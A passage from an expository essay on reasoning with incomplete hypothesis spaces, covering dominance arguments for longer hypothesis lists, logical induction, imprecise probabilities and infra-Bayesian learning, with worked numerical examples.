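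A common reply is that considering more hypotheses helps on average. The table below shows a test of this claim, in which the penalty for a forecast is its squared difference from the coin's real chance of heads.

| The coin's real chance of heads | Ann's penalty (forecast 0.84) | Beth's penalty (forecast 0.93) | Ann's posterior | Beth's posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.117 | 0.182 | 0.146 | 0.067 |
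| 0.9 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.854 | 0.393 |
| 1 | 0.025 | 0.005 | not considered | 0.539 |

Averaged with Beth's posteriors, the penalties are 0.023 for Ann's forecast and 0.015 for Beth's, so Beth expects the longer list to do better. Averaged with Ann's, they are 0.020 and 0.027, so Ann expects the shorter list to do better. Before rounding, the expected advantage is exactly the same in both cases, about 0.007. Each is bound to expect her own list to do better, because the average penalty calculated with any probability is lowest for a forecast of that same probability. Saying that Beth's list is better on average therefore assumes that her prior is the right one for calculating the average, which is what the argument was supposed to show.

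A better argument for the longer list does not depend on either prior being right. Beth gives two thirds of her prior to Ann's hypotheses, in the same proportions as Ann does, so by the dominance inequality she gives any sequence of tosses at least two thirds of the probability that Ann gives it. If the fourth toss lands tails, it refutes the hypothesis that the coin always lands heads. Beth's probability for the tosses so far is then exactly two thirds of Ann's, and their forecasts are identical from then on. If the coin always lands heads, Ann's probability for the sequence eventually shrinks by 10% with every toss, while Beth's never falls below 1/3. After 50 heads, Beth's probability is 130 times Ann's.

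Beth has in effect gained protection in exchange for a small possible loss in her record. The size of that loss depends on how much of the prior the new hypotheses take. If she had added 1,000 of them and given all 1,002 the same prior, her record could have fallen to about a five-hundredth of Ann's. The guarantee also requires her to add the hypotheses before the tosses, so it does not protect people who tailor hypotheses to past data. It applies to the whole record, not to the next forecast. Gelman and Shalizi say that results of this kind reveal "nothing about extrapolation to so-far unobserved cases". Someone making a single bet on a fair coin after three heads would have been better off with Ann's list.

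### Reasoners who do not know all of logic

The textbook ideal also demands logical omniscience, which is impossible too and raises the same question of whether a standard nobody can meet is the right one for real people. A person can fall short of logical omniscience even after considering every hypothesis. Someone wondering about the millionth digit of π, for example, knows all ten possibilities and lacks only the calculation.

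In *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967), Ian Hacking addressed logical omniscience by suggesting that what counts as possible for a person should depend on what she knows rather than on what logic allows. If she doesn't know that a statement is false, it is possible for her, and she may give it some probability even if it can be disproved. When she works out the proof, she learns something, just as she would by looking out of the window. Garber later used a similar idea to explain how an old fact could support a new theory.

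Hacking's suggestion affects the betting argument because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on Dutch books points out, the argument's force depends on what makes a loss "sure". If a sure loss is one that logic guarantees, then anyone who gives a probability of 0.1 to a false statement about π is open to one, and the argument implies that she must know all of mathematics to be rational. She is doing nothing wrong if the loss also has to be one she could foresee. The entry notes that when a person has no idea whether a statement is a logical truth, a confidence of 50% seems more reasonable than certainty.

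### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, turned the betting argument into a standard for reasoners with limited computing power. The reasoner assigns every mathematical statement a price between 0 and 1 and revises the prices each day, while a separate program proves more and more theorems. Traders, which are strategies that a computer can carry out reasonably fast, buy and sell statements at the reasoner's prices, and a statement pays 1 if it is true. The reasoner meets the standard if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

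Suppose the theorem-prover proves a new theorem of some recognisable kind every day, and the reasoner keeps pricing the next one at 0.8. A trader who spotted the pattern could buy it each day and gain 0.2 the day after, so the trader's total profit would grow without limit. The reasoner must therefore price such theorems closer and closer to 1 before the theorem-prover proves them. If no fast strategy can predict certain distant digits of π better than chance, the reasoner must eventually give each possible digit a probability of about 10%.

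Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer can meet this standard. Their program considers more and more traders over time and sets prices at which those traders together can gain almost nothing. They also proved that the prices obey the rules of probability in the limit.

No trader needs a hypothesis about the whole world. A trader can bet only on statements of a single kind, so the reasoner can learn a pattern in one area even if it has no correct account of the others. The list of traders must still be complete in one sense, since it eventually includes every fast trading strategy. A computer can produce that list, but not the list of all computable hypotheses that give probabilities to every sequence.

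Putnam's argument still has some force. Some statements are true exactly when the reasoner assigns them a probability below 0.5. The reasoner's probabilities for such statements settle close to 0.5, and it never learns to predict them. Traders can't exploit this, because they would have to react to tiny differences around 0.5, and the standard allows only strategies that vary smoothly with the probability.

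The guarantees put almost no limits on the prices a reasoner sets on any particular day. A reasoner could set absurd prices for the first billion days and still meet the standard, because traders could make only limited profits in that time. The known method is also far too slow to use. Logical induction shows that a demanding standard of rationality need not require omniscience or a complete set of hypotheses about the world, but it doesn't help a doctor treat a patient.

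### Using a set of probabilities

Reasoners who can't justify a single probability may use a range instead. The theory of imprecise probability represents a person's opinion as a set of probability functions. If she is between 50% and 70% sure of rain, the set includes functions that give rain each probability in that range. When she gets new evidence, she conditionalises every function in the set on it.

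An experiment by Daniel Ellsberg, which Norton describes, shows the appeal of representing belief with a range of probabilities instead of a single number. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. In both cases a person has no reason to expect red more than black, so a single probability for red would have to be 0.5. Yet Ellsberg suggested that most people would rather bet on the urn whose contents they know. Assigning red a range of 0 to 1 for the second urn distinguishes it from the first.

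The guarantee depends on the decision rule. One cautious rule is to choose the action with the best worst case across the set. In the rash example, where the probability of disease A ranged from 0.08 to 0.95, the drug's worst-case expected value is −0.38, counting its benefit to a patient with A as 1. Withholding it is worth 0, so the doctor withholds it. If the right probability is anywhere in her range, her choice has an expected value at least as high as its worst case. The drawback is that she withholds the drug even if the right probability of A is 0.95.

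Using a range of priors can also make it hard to learn from evidence. Suppose the doctor's prior for the disease in the clinic runs from 0.01 to 0.5. A positive test raises the bottom of the range to 0.15 and the top to 0.95, which makes the range wider. If her prior runs from 0 to 1, so does her posterior, whatever the test shows. She then avoids unjustified assumptions but can't learn anything from the test. To learn, she has to rule out some priors, and she needs a reason for doing so.

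A set of probability functions doesn't supply missing hypotheses either, if all the functions cover the same possibilities. Norton thinks using such sets disguises the limits of probability. He argues that they either fail to represent ignorance properly or succeed only by relying on a different logic. This criticism is too harsh for the doctor's purposes, because the range of probabilities shows her when a decision depends on something she doesn't know.

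### Hypotheses that describe part of the world

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, combines sets of probabilities with learning. They developed it for AI agents that can't include the true world in their hypothesis spaces, the situation Demski and Garrabrant described. Each hypothesis is a set of probability functions and can describe one feature of the world while leaving the rest open.

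Suppose an agent guesses an endless sequence of bits and earns a dollar for each correct guess. Every second bit is 0, and a process too complicated for the agent to model produces the others. An ordinary Bayesian agent needs a hypothesis that gives a probability to every bit, and all of its hypotheses may be wrong about the bits from the complicated process. An infra-Bayesian agent can use the hypothesis "every second bit is 0, and the others could be anything" and choose the strategy with the best worst case. It guesses 0 for the predictable bits and tosses a fair coin for the rest. This earns an average of $75 per 100 guesses, as long as the other bits don't depend on the tosses.

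The agent begins with a prior over many such partial hypotheses and has to learn which to rely on. Ordinary conditionalisation, applied separately to every function in a set, can lead an agent to abandon a plan it had good reason to adopt, so Kosoy and Appel's updating rule also keeps track of how well the agent would have done if events had gone differently. If the agent can learn and can recover from its early mistakes, its long-run reward approaches at least what it could have guaranteed had it known from the start which partial hypothesis was true.

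That is a much weaker condition than having the whole truth on the list, and a small agent in a large world could plausibly meet it. But the agent may give up a lot by preparing for the worst case, and the theory is still far from practical use. Its guarantee also covers only features that some hypothesis on the list describes. If no hypothesis described every second bit, the agent could guess by tossing a coin forever and earn $50 per 100 guesses.
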